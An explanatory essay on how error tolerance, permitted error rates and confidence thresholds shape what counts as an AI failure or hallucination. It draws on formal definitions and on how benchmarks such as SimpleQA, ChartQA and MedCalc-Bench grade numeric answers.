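# Why error tolerance matters when defining AI failure

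## What must be fixed before an answer can be called a failure

Error tolerance is the amount of error people accept from a system before they say it has failed. For artificial intelligence (AI), setting it means choosing how far an answer may be from the truth and still count as correct, how often a system may exceed that limit, and how a grader treats a refusal to answer. These choices matter because many published claims about AI systems are counts of failures. For example, they can greatly change the measured rate at which a chatbot "hallucinates", or gives plausible but wrong answers, even when the chatbot stays the same.

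The square root of 2 begins 1.41421356 and its decimals never end, so no finite decimal equals it. Suppose someone asks for its decimal value and gets 1.414, which is off by about 0.0002. Whether this answer is a failure depends on how much error the asker can accept. If errors up to 0.001 are acceptable, 1.414 is correct but 1.41, off by about 0.004, is wrong. If errors up to 0.01 are acceptable, both are correct. If no error is acceptable, every finite decimal fails.

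The tolerance, written κ (the Greek letter kappa), is the largest distance at which an answer still counts as correct. The symbol comes from Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), who build κ into their definition of failure in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, a mathematical work on what a computer program can and cannot answer reliably. They note that the tolerance is unavoidable when a problem has only irrational solutions, because the programs they study can output only rational numbers (ratios of whole numbers). Alan Turing had already addressed this in 1936 by treating a number as computable if some program can approximate it as closely as anyone likes. On this view, knowing the square root of 2 means being able to meet any tolerance someone names. In the modern wording, the program receives a whole number n and returns a fraction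 within 2⁻ⁿ of the target, so the result is good to about a thousandth when n = 10 and about a millionth when n = 20.

Many questions need no error tolerance κ. A yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, and Bastounis and colleagues drop the tolerance in such cases. For other questions, the distance between answers can be measured, and how much error to allow depends on the purpose. A quiz may require an exact birth year, while a historian dating an unsigned letter may accept an error of five years either way. A single tolerance can also be too crude. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the capacity limit of an elevator as a case where errors have serious consequences and overestimates are especially bad. With a κ of 50 kilograms, a sign that is 50 kilograms too high counts the same as one that is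 50 kilograms too low, though only the first could lead people to overload the elevator.

### Correct, wrong or abstained

Once κ is in place, any answer is either correct or wrong. A system can also decline to answer, so Kalai and colleagues sort responses into correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions, a scheme they describe as deliberately simple. An abstention is an explicit refusal to commit, such as "I don't know" or a request for more context. Some responses are hard to classify, such as "I would guess 1912", which names a year but expresses doubt about it. A program that runs forever without producing anything has not abstained, and Bastounis and colleagues count it as having failed.

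A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns from a large body of text to predict the next word, and it writes an answer by adding one likely word after another. A date is likely to follow "was born on", so the model produces one even if its training text didn't contain that person's birthday. In that case, the date will have the right format but will probably be wrong.

A model that lacks a fact can easily give a wrong answer, but some models abstain almost every time. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot, asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, gave three different dates, all wrong. In a larger test, for the microbiology paper *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers asked 57 language models about 200 made-up species, with a prompt that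 explicitly allowed the reply "NA" for an unknown species. Of the 11,399 responses, 66% declined to answer, 33.6% assigned a category to a species that does not exist, and 0.3% failed silently by producing no result. The rate of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst.

### Three thresholds that are easy to confuse

Suppose a company advertises a tool for estimating the heights of buildings as "95% accurate". This could mean that each estimate is within 5% of the true height, that 95 estimates in 100 are close enough by some unstated standard, or that the tool gives an estimate only when its confidence is at least 95%. A tool could satisfy any one of these claims while failing the other two.

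The first reading is about the tolerance κ, which applies to one answer at a time. The second is about the permitted error rate δ (delta), which is how often a system may give an answer outside the tolerance and still count as reliable. No single answer can satisfy or violate δ, because it applies to a batch of answers or to a probability. The third is about the confidence threshold t. Answering scores better than abstaining when the probability of being correct is above t. A system has to apply t before anyone has checked the answer, using only its own estimate of that probability. The right t depends on the stakes. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up elevator limit, so it makes sense to require more confidence before a system answers the elevator question.

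The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) accuracy standard for home blood glucose meters shows how changing only one of the three can turn a pass into a failure. The 2003 version required 95% of readings at higher glucose levels to fall within 20% of the laboratory value, according to *ISO accuracy standards* on the patient website Diabetes.co.uk. The 2013 version requires at least 95% to fall within 15% once glucose reaches 100 milligrams per decilitre, according to MDedge's *Performance Requirements for Glucometer Systems*. If the laboratory value is 200, a reading of 236 is off by 18%, which is within the 2003 limit but outside the 2013 one. Suppose a meter takes 100 readings at that level, and 96 are within 20% of the laboratory value but only 91 are within 15%. The same meter meets the 2003 requirement and fails the 2013 one, because κ fell from 20% to 15% while δ stayed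 at 5%, and neither requirement includes a t.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that at least 95% of a glucose meter's readings fall within 15% of the reference value and at least 99% within 20%, MDedge reports. In a batch of 1,000 readings, up to 50 may be off by more than 15%, but no more than 10 of them by more than 20%. An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing how large an error must be to count. The FDA's recommendation specifies both, and it allows larger errors less often. Klonoff, Parkes and Kovatchev also separated the two questions when they tested meters already on the market. Their protocol first defines when a single reading complies (within 15%, at higher glucose levels) and then sets how many complying readings a meter needs to pass.

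The theory of machine learning has separated closeness from frequency since the 1980s. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked when a program can learn a concept from randomly drawn examples. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, his learner must produce a rule that gives no false positives and misses at most a fraction 1/h of the positive cases. For h = 100, this means at least a 99% chance of a rule that misses at most 1% of those cases. Valiant uses h for both limits but remarks that two independent parameters would be more precise. The framework is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, and Haussler (2017), in *Overview of the Probably Approximately Correct (PAC) Learning Framework*, surveys it and credits Valiant with the idea. Kun (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct*, explains the name through a game in which one player picks an interval on the number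 line and hands out sample numbers, and the other tries to work out where the interval begins and ends. Finitely many samples can never determine the endpoints exactly, but the second player can name an interval that will mislabel few future numbers (approximately correct) and can do so in most rounds (probably). The match with κ and δ is loose because Valiant's "approximately" measures a share of cases and not a numerical distance, so a rule that is "1% off" in his sense is completely wrong on 1% of the cases.

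The three thresholds are separate settings, but κ affects what a system should do at a given t. Suppose a careful estimator believes a tower is about 120 metres tall, with an uncertainty that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 metres. The chance that "120" is within 10 metres of the true height is then about 95%, and the chance that it is within 1 metre is about 16%. With t at 0.75, the estimator should answer if the tolerance is 10 metres and abstain if it is 1 metre, even though its knowledge of the tower is the same. A system that does not know the tolerance cannot work out how likely it is to be correct, so it cannot apply t sensibly.

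### Calibration and coverage

Using t also presupposes that a system is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with a weather forecaster, an example from the statistician A. P. Dawid. On days when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time. Similarly, if a question-answering system gives 50 answers, each with a stated confidence of 80%, it is calibrated at that level if 40 of them are correct. If only 30 are correct, its success rate is 60% and it is overconfident. At t = 0.75, the overconfident system answers all 50 questions because 80% is above the threshold, but with a 60% success rate it should abstain on every one.

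Calibration is a weaker property than knowledge. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Calibration can also be easier to achieve than knowledge. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can simply say that it doesn't know, while a model that knows some has to judge how confident to be in its answer.

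The option of declining to answer is much older than chatbots. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, where worn type or noise in the device can make a character too unclear to identify with confidence. He treated reading as a problem in statistical decision theory, and one of his formulations minimises the error rate for a given rejection rate, which is the share of characters the machine declines to read. *Classification Reliability and Reject Option*, a lecture from the University of Naples, notes that a rejection can prompt another system or a human supervisor to look again. By the time of Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, the trade-off between errors and rejections had become the way to describe a recogniser's performance, with a rule for optimising it.

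Recent work on language models reports coverage, the share of questions a system answers, more often than its complement, the rejection rate. OpenAI reported results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Out of every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52, got 22 right and 26 wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1, got 24 right and 75 wrong. Coverage was therefore 48% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini.

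Coverage also affects how to read an error rate. The error rates OpenAI lists, 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75% for o4-mini, are shares of all questions, including those the model declined. A user who has just received an answer wants to know the share of answers that are wrong, which is 54% (26 out of 48) for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 76% (75 out of 99) for o4-mini. The newer model still has the lower rate, but the gap falls from 49 percentage points to 22 because much of its original advantage came from answering less often.

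Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the 2026 work, that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Such a model meets any permitted error rate, including δ = 0, at any tolerance. Its coverage is zero, so its error rate among answers is undefined (zero divided by zero). Bastounis and colleagues call a system of this kind "entirely reliable, but not particularly useful". A very large tolerance can also remove errors. With κ = 10, both "3" and "7" count as correct answers for the square root of 2.

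## How a tolerance enters the definition of failure and hallucination

To prove theorems about failure, Bastounis and colleagues need a definition that settles every case, and they give one in the supplement to their paper. They start with a collection of questions, each with its own set of correct answers (Definition 1.1). The answers are points in a metric space, so any two have a distance between them. They define an AI as a computer program that reads a question as a list of rational numbers and outputs its answer in the same form (Definition 1.3).

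One example is a patient who needs a total dose of 1 from two chemotherapy treatments. The first delivers 1/10 per second and the second 1/2 per second, and the goal is to choose treatment times that keep the total as short as possible. The best plan is to use only the second treatment, for 2 seconds, so the set of correct answers has one member, (0, 2). If both treatments deliver 1/2 per second, every way of splitting the 2 seconds is equally good, so the set has infinitely many members, including (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1.5).

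The error of an output is its distance to the nearest correct answer. If Γ(ι) is the output of program Γ on question ι, and Ξ(ι) is the set of correct answers to that question, the error is

dist(Γ(ι), Ξ(ι)) = inf { d(Γ(ι), ξ) : ξ in Ξ(ι) }

Here d is the distance between two points, and "inf" (infimum) means the smallest of these distances, or the limit they approach if there is no smallest one. Suppose both treatments deliver 1/2 per second and a program outputs (1, 1.05). The nearest correct answer is (0.975, 1.025), so the error is about 0.035. A grader who knew only one correct answer, (2, 0), would measure an error of about 1.45 and might reject a nearly perfect plan.

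The same thing can happen with "name a prime number", which Bastounis and colleagues use as an example of a question with infinitely many correct answers. If the reference answer is 7, then 11 is 4 away from it, but its distance to the set of primes is 0. Measuring to the whole set still leaves the tolerance to be chosen. At κ = 1, the number 8 would count as correct because it is 1 away from 7, even though being next to a prime does not make a number nearly prime. For this question, κ has to be below 1.

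*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a correct short factual answer can fail an exact-match check because the list of accepted names omits it. A failed check therefore does not prove that the model hallucinated.

### Endless runs and refusals to answer

A program that runs forever or outputs "I don't know" gives no answer from which to measure a distance, so Bastounis and colleagues set its error by convention. They give an endless run infinite error, which exceeds every tolerance κ, so it always counts as a failure. Outputting "I don't know" never does, because they set its error to zero, which is within every κ, including κ = 0.

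These values work well for comparison with κ, but they would make a poor average. A program with an error of 0.2 on every question could halve its average error by abstaining on half of them, and one endless run would make the average infinite. An abstention also does not count as a correct answer just because its error is zero. The definition of correctness formally covers only outputs that are points in the space, and the later Definition 1.19 lists being correct and saying "I don't know" as separate possibilities.

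Someone who has waited an hour for a program to finish can't tell whether it will run forever or is just slow. Bastounis and colleagues handle this with a "giving up" parameter, which works like a time limit. If the limit is too short, the program says "I don't know." Once it answers at some limit, it must also answer at every longer one.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, also distinguishes abstaining from running forever, and gives an example where the difference matters. A program has to decide which of two non-overlapping sets a number belongs to by listing the members of both sets one by one. It outputs "yes" if the number appears in the first list and "no" if it appears in the second. If the number is in neither set, the program searches forever. It never gives a wrong answer, so it never hallucinates, but by the convention of Bastounis and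 colleagues it fails on every number outside the two sets.

### Correct answers, plain failures and hallucinations

The tolerance, κ, enters in Definition 1.7. A program κ-fails on a question if its error is greater than κ or if it never halts, and otherwise it is κ-correct. Definition 1.8 classifies some of these failures as hallucinations. A program κ-hallucinates when its output is more than κ away from every correct answer to the question but within κ of a correct answer to another question in the collection. This formalizes the idea of a "wrong but plausible" answer, because the output would have been acceptable for a different question of the same kind.

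Suppose every question in a collection has either 0 or 1 as its correct answer, and a program may output any rational number. The correct answer to this question is 0, and the tolerance κ is 0.1. An output of 0.05 is correct because it is within 0.1 of 0. An output of 0.97 is a hallucination because it is more than 0.1 from 0 but within 0.1 of 1. An output of 0.5 is more than 0.1 from both, so it is a failure but not a hallucination (a "plain failure" below).

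Raising κ can never add failures, because an output within a small distance of a correct answer is also within any larger distance. But it can add hallucinations. For example, an output of 1.3 is 1.3 away from the correct answer, 0, and 0.3 away from the other possible answer, 1. It is a plain failure at κ = 0.1, a hallucination at κ = 0.4, and correct at κ = 1.3. The table, which does not appear in the paper, applies the definitions to four outputs when the correct answer is 0.

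| Output | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.4 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 0.5 | plain failure | plain failure | correct | correct |
| 0.97 | hallucination | hallucination | hallucination | correct |
| 1.3 | plain failure | hallucination | hallucination | correct |
| **All failures** | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Hallucinations** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Each classification in the table depends on κ and two distances: a, the distance from the output to the nearest correct answer, and b, the distance to the nearest possible answer. Since every correct answer is also a possible answer, b is never larger than a. The output is a plain failure when κ is less than b, a hallucination when κ is at least b but less than a, and correct when κ is at least a. For the output 0.5, a and b are equal, so it changes directly from plain failure to correct as κ increases.

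A rise in hallucinations therefore does not necessarily mean that a system has got worse. The hallucination count in the table doubles between κ = 0.1 and κ = 0.4, even though the outputs are the same and the grading is more lenient. The total number of failures cannot rise when only the grading becomes more lenient, so it is safer to compare across tolerances.

The table also shows when κ becomes too large for the problem. Once κ reaches 0.5, half the gap between the two possible answers, the output 0.5 counts as correct whether the true answer is 0 or 1. A program that outputs 0.5 for every question would then never fail. Bastounis and colleagues use κ = 0.1 in their main theorem.

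Whether a failure counts as a hallucination also depends on the choice of questions. At κ = 0.1, the output 1.3 is a plain failure, but it becomes a hallucination if someone adds a question whose correct answer is 1.25. So "plausible" in this definition depends on which questions are in the collection, not on how confident or fluent an answer sounds. If the questions ask for birthdays, a wrong but real date is a hallucination, while 31 February is a plain failure.

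Definition 1.11 describes programs whose outputs always lie within some distance α of a possible answer. If α is no larger than κ, every failure of such a program is a hallucination. The four outputs in the table all lie within 0.5 of either 0 or 1, so at κ = 0.6 both remaining failures are hallucinations.

Yes-or-no questions need no κ under these definitions. If the program can output only 0 or 1, its error is either 0 or 1, so the same answers are wrong for every κ below 1. A κ of 1 or more would make every answer correct. Every wrong answer is a possible answer, so any wrong output is a hallucination.

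### Trustworthy means never wrong

Under Definition 1.13, a program is κ-trustworthy if every answer it gives is κ-correct, and it may output "I don't know" any number of times. In the terms used above, the permitted error rate δ is zero. A program that answers a million questions correctly and one incorrectly is therefore not κ-trustworthy, although most people would gladly rely on it.

In Definition 1.15, a trustworthy program's "I don't know" function equals 1 on questions the program answers and 0 on questions where it abstains. This is more detailed than coverage, which gives only the share of questions answered, not which ones. Two programs with 50% coverage can have different functions if one answers the easy half of the questions and the other answers the hard half.

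Raising the tolerance κ can make an untrustworthy program trustworthy but can't do the opposite. If a program's largest error when it answers is 0.3, it is trustworthy exactly when κ is at least 0.3. Calling a program "trustworthy" therefore means little without stating the tolerance, and the word is much stronger here than in ordinary use.

### What other researchers count as a hallucination

Most researchers who write about hallucination do not define it using a distance, and they do not agree on a definition. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched 14 databases and found 333 records that defined the term for language models. They concluded that no consistent definition exists and that some definitions contradict each other. In computer vision around 2000, "hallucination" meant something useful, such as adding plausible pixels to sharpen a blurry image. Differences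 in definition also make results hard to combine, which is one reason *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool the numbers it collected.

The strictest approach compares a system with a single true function, which assigns exactly one right output to each input. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu et al., 2024) takes this approach and defines any mismatch with the function as a hallucination. Read literally, this definition allows neither a tolerance nor a second correct answer. If the function gives 7 for "name a prime number", then 11 and "I don't know" are both hallucinations. The approach suits a proof about what programs can compute, but a hallucination rate measured this way would include many answers that users would accept.

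The 2025 preprint from OpenAI instead divides all plausible texts into two sets, errors and valid texts. A model's error rate is the probability that it produces a text from the error set. "I don't know" belongs to the valid set, so abstaining is never an error. The error set can contain any kind of mistake, including bad spelling. Hallucinations are the errors that contain at least one plausible falsehood.

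This scheme has no κ, but it still depends on a tolerance. Whoever divides the texts must decide whether "about 1.41" is a valid answer for the square root of 2, and that decision serves the same purpose as choosing κ. The scheme covers any text, with or without a natural distance, but its tolerance is no longer a number that readers can see and change.

Definitions of hallucination can also differ within one line of work. OpenAI's page explaining the preprint defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, while Kalai and colleagues add in the published version that the statements are confident. If the true year is 1915, "I would guess 1912" is a hallucination under the first definition, but arguably not under the second.

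Imamura uses the narrowest definition, a wrong "yes" or "no", and does not count abstentions. He chose it to study the problem with computability theory, and says it does not cover every use of the word. The definition matches how Bastounis and colleagues treat yes-or-no questions, so results about such questions carry over easily between the two works.

An older approach compares the output with a source text rather than with the facts. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the standard definition of hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Suppose a tower is 201 metres tall, but a news article says 210 by mistake. Under this definition, a summary of the article that gives the correct height is a hallucination, while one that repeats the error is faithful. This makes sense if the task is to report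 what the article says, but much less sense if the reader wants to know the height of the tower.

A related definition counts any output not grounded in the prompt or the training data as a hallucination. OpenAI's preprint argues that its lower limits on errors also hold under this definition, because it assumes that the training data contain no falsehoods, and a false statement cannot be grounded in data that are all true. Real training data contain falsehoods, so a model can repeat a common misconception from its training text. The two definitions disagree about whether that output is a hallucination, because it is false but grounded.

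*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses the definition that depends least on truth, counting any answer as a hallucination if the system should have abstained. One of its tests gives the model 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, without any supporting text. The test treats abstaining as the right response to every question, so even a correct answer from memory counts as a hallucination, though a user who asked the question would be unlikely to call it one. The paper presents this as a test of whether models abstain when told to, not as a measure of their performance on TruthfulQA.

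### Whether the tolerance makes sense for prose

The examples that suit κ are all about numbers, but chatbots mostly write sentences, and it is hard to say how far apart two sentences are. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, uses "the patient was vomiting" and "the patient's wife was vomiting" to show how much the harm can differ between texts that differ by a single word. If a summary of a medical consultation wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting, it could lead to the wrong care, whereas wrongly reporting that his wife was vomiting probably won't. A distance that counted changed words would not capture this difference in harm.

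*The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) examines how researchers classify hallucinations and omissions in texts generated from data, and proposes a synthesis based on logic. Logic is a natural choice because a sentence either follows from the data or does not, so the definition needs neither a distance nor the tolerance κ.

The objection limits the definitions of Bastounis and colleagues but does not refute them. Their AI outputs lists of numbers, so essays were outside its scope. One can still force prose into the framework by setting the distance between two texts to 0 if they are identical and 1 if they differ. Any κ below 1 then has no effect, as with yes-or-no questions, and the difficult part is deciding which texts belong to the set of correct answers. This makes the framework close to the preprint's division into errors and valid texts.

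Deciding which texts are correct is not easy. Reiter cites readers who disagreed about the basketball report "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage" because some took "frontcourt" to mean two players and others three. He also asks whether it is a hallucination to describe a tourist attraction 10 km away as "close". The distance is known, but there is no agreed limit for "close", and the limit is probably different for a driver and a pedestrian.

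A common fix is to split a text into separate claims and grade each one. The tolerance κ can then be applied again to any claim that contains a number. A grader can allow a year of error in a date and none in a drug dose, even if both appear in the same paragraph. Grading each claim also distinguishes a long text with one mistake from a text that is wrong throughout, which a single verdict on the whole text cannot do. Suppose a text makes 20 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being true. On average, 2% of the claims are false, but about 33% of such texts contain at least one false claim. Anyone who reports only one of these figures should state whether it counts claims or texts.

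Graders can also weight errors by severity. Reiter notes that MQM, an established method for evaluating machine translation, rates errors as major, minor or neutral. He argues that a system with more hallucinations overall may be preferable if fewer of them are damaging. In prose, severity weights work somewhat like a tolerance for numbers, because they keep small errors from counting as much as large ones. But someone has to choose the weights, and the right choice depends on how the reader will use the text.

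There is more than one way to split a text into claims, and Reiter reports that the number of hallucinations can depend on how someone analyses the text. For example, a biography might say "born in Paris in 1912" and have the right city but the wrong year. A grader who treats the phrase as one claim finds an error rate of 100%, while a grader who treats it as two finds 50%. Comparing systems is fair only if the same splitting rule applies to all of them.

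Some errors also arise only when claims are combined. One of Reiter's examples is a basketball report that says Marc Gasol scored 18 points, "leading the Grizzlies", and that Isaiah Thomas added 15. Both statements are true, so a grader who checks each one separately will find no error, but Thomas played for the opposing team, and most readers will conclude that the two were teammates. Reiter thinks anything that leads readers to a false belief should count as a hallucination, even if it is literally true. That standard fits what readers care about, but it requires graders to predict what readers will infer, which is harder than checking a fact.

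Contradictions cause a similar problem. If a medical summary reports "no family history of bowel issues" and also a father with colon cancer, at least one of those statements must be wrong. A grader who compares them can see this without knowing the patient's actual history, but a grader who judges each one separately may have no grounds to reject either.

Grading claims also depends on what counts as support. A reader's comment on Reiter's post describes a summary that mentions insulin dependency when the source mentions diabetes but not insulin dependency. The claim follows if the source specifies type 1 diabetes, but it needs further evidence if the source specifies type 2. A grader without medical knowledge could easily treat the two cases alike.

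A grader who checks only the claims in a text will miss what the text leaves out. If a patient was vomiting and the summary doesn't mention it, the grader has no false claim to mark. A summary could get a perfect score by making one safe claim and omitting everything else, much as a system can avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know". To catch omissions, graders need a list of what the summary should contain, and they have to decide how many missing items to accept.

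## How benchmarks apply a tolerance and how scores change with it

Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems, avoid many of the difficulties of grading prose by requiring short answers. If the answer is a number, the grader still needs a rule for how much error to accept. Some benchmarks allow no error, others allow a fixed percentage, and a few let another AI system decide without giving it a figure.

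### The rules in use

Exact match sets κ to zero, which suits counts and identifiers, but someone still has to decide which forms of an answer are equal. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026) uses a language model as the grader, with instructions to accept "0.5" for "1/2", 100 cm for 1 m and 96.56 km/h for 60 mph. Because 60 mph is actually 96.56064 km/h, the instructions add "if approximately equal", which introduces a small tolerance for unit conversion.

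*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions. The grader is also a language model, and it is instructed that a number must be "correct to the last significant figure" of the reference answer. If the reference is "120k", then 115k and 124k are correct and 113k is wrong. The tolerance here is about 5,000, or 4%, but it depends on how many digits the reference has. One SimpleQA question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the reference is 8,282. Taken literally, the rule allows an error of half a volunteer, or 0.006%, which is almost 700 times stricter than the tolerance for "120k".

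One example in the instructions also contradicts their rule. It is meant to show that an answer may leave out the unit, but it accepts "1.75" for a height of 1.73 m, which differs in the last figure. A grading model that follows the example will be more lenient than one that follows the rule.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of the test by Google researchers, replaced the rule with an acceptable range written into each numeric reference answer. The researchers sorted 201 such answers by what the number measures. Of these, 89, mostly small counts, require an exact match, 84 allow about 1%, and 12 very large quantities allow about 5%. The researchers excluded the other 16, which were identifiers or errors. The accepted range for the volunteers question is now 8,199 to 8,365, so an answer of 8,333 changed from wrong to correct. So did an answer that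 was off by 46 in a count of 2.1 million visitors to Edinburgh Castle.

Stated ranges are sometimes stricter. In the new instructions, the example "120k" has a range of 118k to 122k, so 115k and 124k, which both passed before, now fail.

ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, accepts a number if it is within 5% of the reference. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) writes the rule as

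|answer − reference| / |reference| ≤ 0.05

and requires an exact match for anything that is not a number. According to *ChartAgent* (2025), the same 5% appears in PlotQA, ChartBench and several other works on chart reading.

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) requires exact answers to some questions and allows a tolerance on others. Each of its 1,047 questions gives a patient note and asks for a medical value, such as a kidney function estimate or a pneumonia severity score. Dates and scores that add up points must match exactly. Laboratory values, physical measurements and drug dosages may be off by up to 5%.

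*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by subject experts, gives its grader more discretion. The grader, OpenAI's model o3-mini, compares each answer with the reference and allows for "equivalent formats (e.g., decimals vs. fractions or estimations)". That description sets no limit on how far off an estimation may be.

A judge's instructions can also use closeness to test whether an answer shows knowledge of a fact. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) studies whether a model still knows a fact after training meant to remove it. If the reference is 73 seconds, its judge accepts 73.5 seconds because nobody would guess that number by chance, but rejects "about a minute" because anybody could. A user who only needs a rough duration might accept "about a minute".

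Most of these rules are still in use in 2026. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) applies the 5% rule to ChartQA, and *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) uses SimpleQA Verified. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) uses a corrected release of MedCalc-Bench. Grading is less consistent for the original SimpleQA. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) copied the last-significant-figure rule and also applied it to a second benchmark, while *Cortex* (2026) grades SimpleQA with a much shorter prompt that has no rule for numbers. Two published SimpleQA scores may therefore reflect different tolerances.

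### Absolute and relative tolerance

An absolute tolerance is a fixed amount, such as 2 km. A relative tolerance is a share of the reference answer, such as 5%, so one rule can cover both a chart of rainfall in millimetres and a chart of revenue in billions. The κ of Bastounis and colleagues is an absolute tolerance, so a 5% rule means choosing a new κ for each question, such as 5 when the reference answer is 100 and 500 when it is 10,000.

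Relative tolerance works poorly when the true value is near zero, and if the value is exactly 0, the formula divides by zero. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* avoids this by never dividing by less than 10⁻⁸, but an answer must then be within 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of 0 to pass. A system that reads the value as 0.1 on an axis that runs to 100 fails, even though it has read the chart well.

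Both kinds of tolerance can depend on the unit. An absolute tolerance of 0.5 is meaningless without one, because half a metre and half a kilometre are very different errors. A relative tolerance allows the same error in miles as in kilometres, since the error and the reference value change by the same factor, but it allows a different error if the new scale has a different zero point. For example, 10 °C is 50 °F or about 283 kelvins, so a tolerance of 5% allows an error of 0.5 °C if calculated in Celsius, about 1.4 °C in Fahrenheit and about 14 °C in kelvins.

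Calendar years have the same problem, because the year 0 is an arbitrary starting point. If the correct answer is 1990, a 5% margin accepts every year from 1891 to 2089. *EvoChart* (2024) criticises ChartQA's rule for treating 1995 and 2008 as the same answer. *ChartQAPro* (2025), a harder successor to ChartQA, keeps the 5% margin for other numbers but requires an exact match for years. A 5% margin can be sensible for lengths of time. For a reign that lasted 20 years, it allows an error of one year.

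*EvoChart* also varies the tolerance depending on whether the chart prints the value. The answer must match a printed value exactly, but it may be off by up to 5% if the reader has to estimate the value from the height of a bar.

When answers are whole numbers, a percentage tolerance can unintentionally require an exact match. With a 5% tolerance, a reference answer of 7 allows an error of only 0.35, so only 7 passes. From 20 upwards, the neighbouring whole numbers pass too. Accounts of MedCalc-Bench differ on whether point scores get this tolerance. Khandekar and colleagues require an exact match for point scores, whereas *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) describes a 5% tolerance for all numeric answers. The two rules give the same results for reference scores below 20, but if the reference is 25, the 5%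 rule also accepts 24 and 26.

Programmers often combine the two kinds of tolerance and accept an answer if its error is below a fixed amount or a percentage, whichever is larger. The fixed amount applies near zero, where the percentage becomes too strict. That fixed amount still has to suit the unit, and years still need a separate rule.

### Regrading the same answers

A hypothetical system abstains on two of ten numeric questions and answers the other eight with relative errors of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 2, 4, 6, 12 and 40%. The table shows the number of each outcome at four tolerances.

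| Relative tolerance | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 1% | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 5% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The number of correct answers rises from one to six as the tolerance increases, even though the answers stay the same. How fast it rises depends on how the errors are distributed. No answer here has an error between 0.9% and 2%, so raising the tolerance from 1% to 1.9% adds no correct answers, but raising it to 2% adds one.

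The tolerance can also decide which of two systems scores higher. Suppose a second system abstains on two of the same questions, gets four exactly right and misses the other four by 20%. It has four correct answers at every tolerance in the table, so it ranks ahead of the first system at 0% and 1% but behind it at 5% and 10%. Both rankings are valid, because the second system gives more exact answers while the first gives more answers within 5%.

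*PlotPick* (2026) tests how well general AI models that accept images can recover the numbers behind a chart, and compares them with DePlot, an older model built for that job. It scores every system at tolerances of 1, 2, 5 and 10%. At 1% on charts from PlotQA, Gemini 3 Flash and DePlot tie at 82.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is about 8 points behind. At 10%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also ahead of DePlot, and Gemini 3 Flash leads DePlot by 2.5 points. Five of the six general models lose more than twice as much as DePlot when the tolerance tightens from 10% to 1%, which suggests that their readings are often close but less often precise.

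*PlotPick* used a 5% tolerance for its main results and reports choosing it after the results were known. This disclosure matters because the standing of the two strongest general models against DePlot on PlotQA depends on the tolerance. The other four general models trail DePlot at every tolerance. On a second set of charts, eight of nine general models beat DePlot at all four tolerances. *ChartAgent* recomputed the accuracy of ten leading systems at several tolerances and found the same system in first place each time, although all the scores rose as the tolerance widened. Changing the tolerance can always change a system's score, but it can change the ranking only when systems have close scores or make errors of different sizes.

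Haas and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro's SimpleQA score rose from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions when they switched from significant figures to stated ranges. (The score, F1, averages the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.) Only about a fifth of the questions have numeric answers, so roughly one numeric answer in ten must have changed from wrong to correct to produce the 1.9-point rise.

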